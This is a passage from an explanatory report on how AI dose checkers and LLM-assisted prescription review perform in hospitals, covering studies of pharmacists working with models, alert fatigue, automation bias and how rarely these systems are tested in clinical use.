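Companies have started to compete on this kind of check. Landi (2026), in *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems*, reports that Doximity, which sells AI tools to hospitals, has launched DoseCheck and made clinical reliability a major part of its marketing. Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, reports that the company released research in October 2026 in which its dose checker outperformed general-purpose AI models.

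This is a company's test of its own product, published while the company was competing with the makers of those models. The result may be right, but a hospital would need an independent test before relying on it. Hospitals also need to know whether the product does better than their existing dose rules, which a comparison with general chatbots does not show.

Outside researchers at Stanford, Harvard and the ARISE network have tested another Doximity product, its assistant, on a benchmark called NOHARM (Fortune, 2026). They ran 1,100 real cases through a range of AI systems and collected about 13,000 judgments from doctors. Doximity's assistant came first, although OpenEvidence disputes its score. Across all the systems, 76.6% of the harmful errors were omissions. A dose checker, which corrects wrong doses, cannot supply a test or treatment that the answer left out.

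### Pharmacists working with a model

A pharmacist can notice a missing drug, question a diagnosis and overrule a bad alert. Evidence suggests pharmacists catch many more errors with a model's help, at least on simple prescriptions. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) installed Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on a Shanghai hospital's own server. The system used each prescribed drug's code to look up its package insert, then added the relevant sections to the prompt.

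Unlike similarity search, looking up text by a correct code cannot bring back a passage about a related drug. If the system finds no match, it sends the drug to a pharmacist for a full manual check. Adding the inserts reduced the share of prescriptions with a hallucination from 19.7% to 4.7%. Eight of the ten remaining hallucinations were about drug interactions, mostly in prescriptions for more than two drugs.

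Two junior pharmacists each reviewed 213 past prescriptions, about half of them alone and the other half with the model's alerts. They took a two-week break between the halves, and the reviews with alerts could come before or after it. More senior pharmacists had judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate.

| Reviewer | Faulty prescriptions found (of 62) | Sound ones flagged (of 151) | Accuracy | Minutes per prescription |
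|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 34 | 9 | 82.6% | 2.33 |
| Model alone | 62 | 15 | 93.0% | Not compared |
| Pharmacist with model | 61 | 5 | 97.2% | 1.12 |

The combination worked because the pharmacists dismissed most of the model's false alarms but only one genuine alert. The review times exclude the 15 to 30 seconds the model took per prescription, because the hospital ran it in advance.

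Most errors in this sample were drugs that did not match the recorded diagnosis, and the rest were wrong doses or duplicate treatments. These errors suit the system because a package insert can help to settle all of them. None of the prescriptions had a confirmed contraindication or a clinically significant interaction, so the perfect detection rate does not apply to those dangers. The system also had no access to patients' allergies, kidney function or earlier prescriptions. More experienced pharmacists might have gained less from it.

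The benefit was smaller and less certain in harder cases. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) put 91 errors into 40 detailed case descriptions from 16 specialties. The typical case had 13 medication orders, compared with two drugs per prescription in Liu and colleagues' sample. Six pharmacists found 46% of the errors alone and 61% with a model, but the differences between pharmacists alone, the model alone and the two together were not statistically significant. Of the errors that could cause serious harm, the model alone found 52%, and a pharmacist with the model found 66%.

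Ong and colleagues built versions of five models that retrieved medical text before answering. Retrieval improved all of them except the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which found 51% of the errors without it and 49% with it. The researchers therefore gave the pharmacists the version without retrieval, so the improvement from 46% to 61% is evidence only about working with a language model that does not read retrieved text.

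### False alarms and alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many useless ones. Ong and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors ignored or overrode up to 95% of safety alerts. Some of those overrides were surely right, since nearly half the alerts from the older rule system in Zhu and colleagues' test were wrong. But a doctor who has dismissed many pointless warnings may dismiss the next one without reading it.

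How many alerts are useful depends on how common errors are. Let $s$ be the share of faulty prescriptions that the system flags, $c$ the share of sound ones that it passes, and $\pi$ the share of all prescriptions that are faulty. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+(1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

Liu and colleagues' model flagged every faulty prescription and cleared about 90% of the sound ones. In their sample, where 29% of prescriptions were faulty, about 80% of its alerts were correct. If only 5% were faulty, 1,000 prescriptions would produce 50 genuine alerts and about 95 false ones, so only about 35% of alerts would be correct. Pharmacists would then have much more reason to distrust the software, even though its error rates on faulty and sound prescriptions had not changed.

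A hospital can reduce alerts by raising the threshold for showing them, though it will then miss more errors. Better patient information can reduce false alarms without increasing missed errors. For example, an alert about a drug's effect on the kidneys is unnecessary if the system has a recent normal kidney test. This is one reason to use a language model to read the notes, provided that a wrong or outdated note cannot switch off a warning the patient needs.

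### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion in place of one's own judgment, is the human counterpart of over-reliance on retrieved text. In Liu and colleagues' study, the pharmacists accepted 5 of the model's 15 false alarms. They still had fewer false alarms overall with the model than when working alone, when they flagged 9 sound prescriptions.

Ong and colleagues found that the pharmacists identified 52% of dosing errors by themselves but only 43% with the model, although it helped them with every other kind of error. The model had no curated drug reference, and recommended doses vary between countries and hospitals, so its advice may have led pharmacists to abandon correct judgments. The study was too small to establish this, but the result is a good reason to connect the model to a dose table before asking it about doses.

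Reviewers also catch some kinds of error much more often than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial at a children's emergency department. An AI model drafted 58 of the 117 discharge documents analysed, and clinicians edited 48 of these drafts. They removed 18 of the model's 22 unsupported additions but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly.

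The difference is understandable, because an invented finding may surprise the doctor who examined the child, while an expanded abbreviation looks like a tidier version of the doctor's own note. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulfate, and each looks like normal medical language. The trial's assessors judged that none of the discrepancies in the final records was seriously harmful. But a wrong expansion left in the chart can mislead a model that retrieves it at a later visit.

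Edits can also remove useful material. JUCM, an urgent care journal, summarises a South Korean study in which six doctors wrote emergency discharge notes for 50 cases with and without a model's draft. Using the drafts cut the median writing time from 69.5 to 32 seconds and raised the notes' completeness score from 4.03 to 4.23 on a five-point scale. The unedited drafts scored 4.34, so the doctors' editing lost some of the information in them.

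Medical regulators treat the doctor as the final safeguard. In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, Ashoo (2026) points out that a 2024 policy from the US Federation of State Medical Boards holds physicians responsible for any harm that results from their use of AI, while accepting that they may be unable to explain how a system reached its recommendation. Ashoo questions whether physicians can still meet that expectation, since in a growing number of studies they often miss errors in AI-generated medical information. Holding doctors responsible gives them a reason to check, but they also need time and an independent source to check against.

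It may help if pharmacists record a verdict before seeing the model's alerts. The alerts then cannot influence that first judgment, but the model would save much less time. Liu and colleagues suggest a quicker precaution, auditing some of the prescriptions that the model did not flag. Without such an audit, busy pharmacists may look only at the alerts, and no one would learn what the model misses.

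### How rarely researchers test these systems in use

Most of this evidence comes from past prescriptions, written cases or exam questions, which is typical of the field. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of retrieval-based language models in health care, published or posted between January 2024 and May 2026. In 140 of them, researchers tested the system only offline, away from clinical work. The other 17 (10.8%) included a test within a clinical workflow, a prospective study or an evaluation of a system in use.

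The review also found that few studies examined the steps at which over-reliance occurs. Only 47 measured the search separately from the final answer, 45 included a formal safety evaluation, and 22 checked evidence at a fine level, such as claim by claim. People judged the output in 94 studies, but only 26 of those reported how well the judges agreed. The 17 studies in clinical settings seldom covered contradictory sources or safety, so they provide limited evidence about what happens when a hospital's system retrieves something false.

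Offline tests are still a sensible place to start, because researchers can plant a dangerous dose without putting a patient at risk. They cannot show whether a pharmacist at the end of a long shift will read the alert, or whether a doctor will override it. The pharmacists who took part in Liu and colleagues' research knew they were in a study, and their decisions could not affect any patient. A trial during ordinary work would need to count errors that reached patients and correct prescriptions that alerts delayed, as well as minutes saved.
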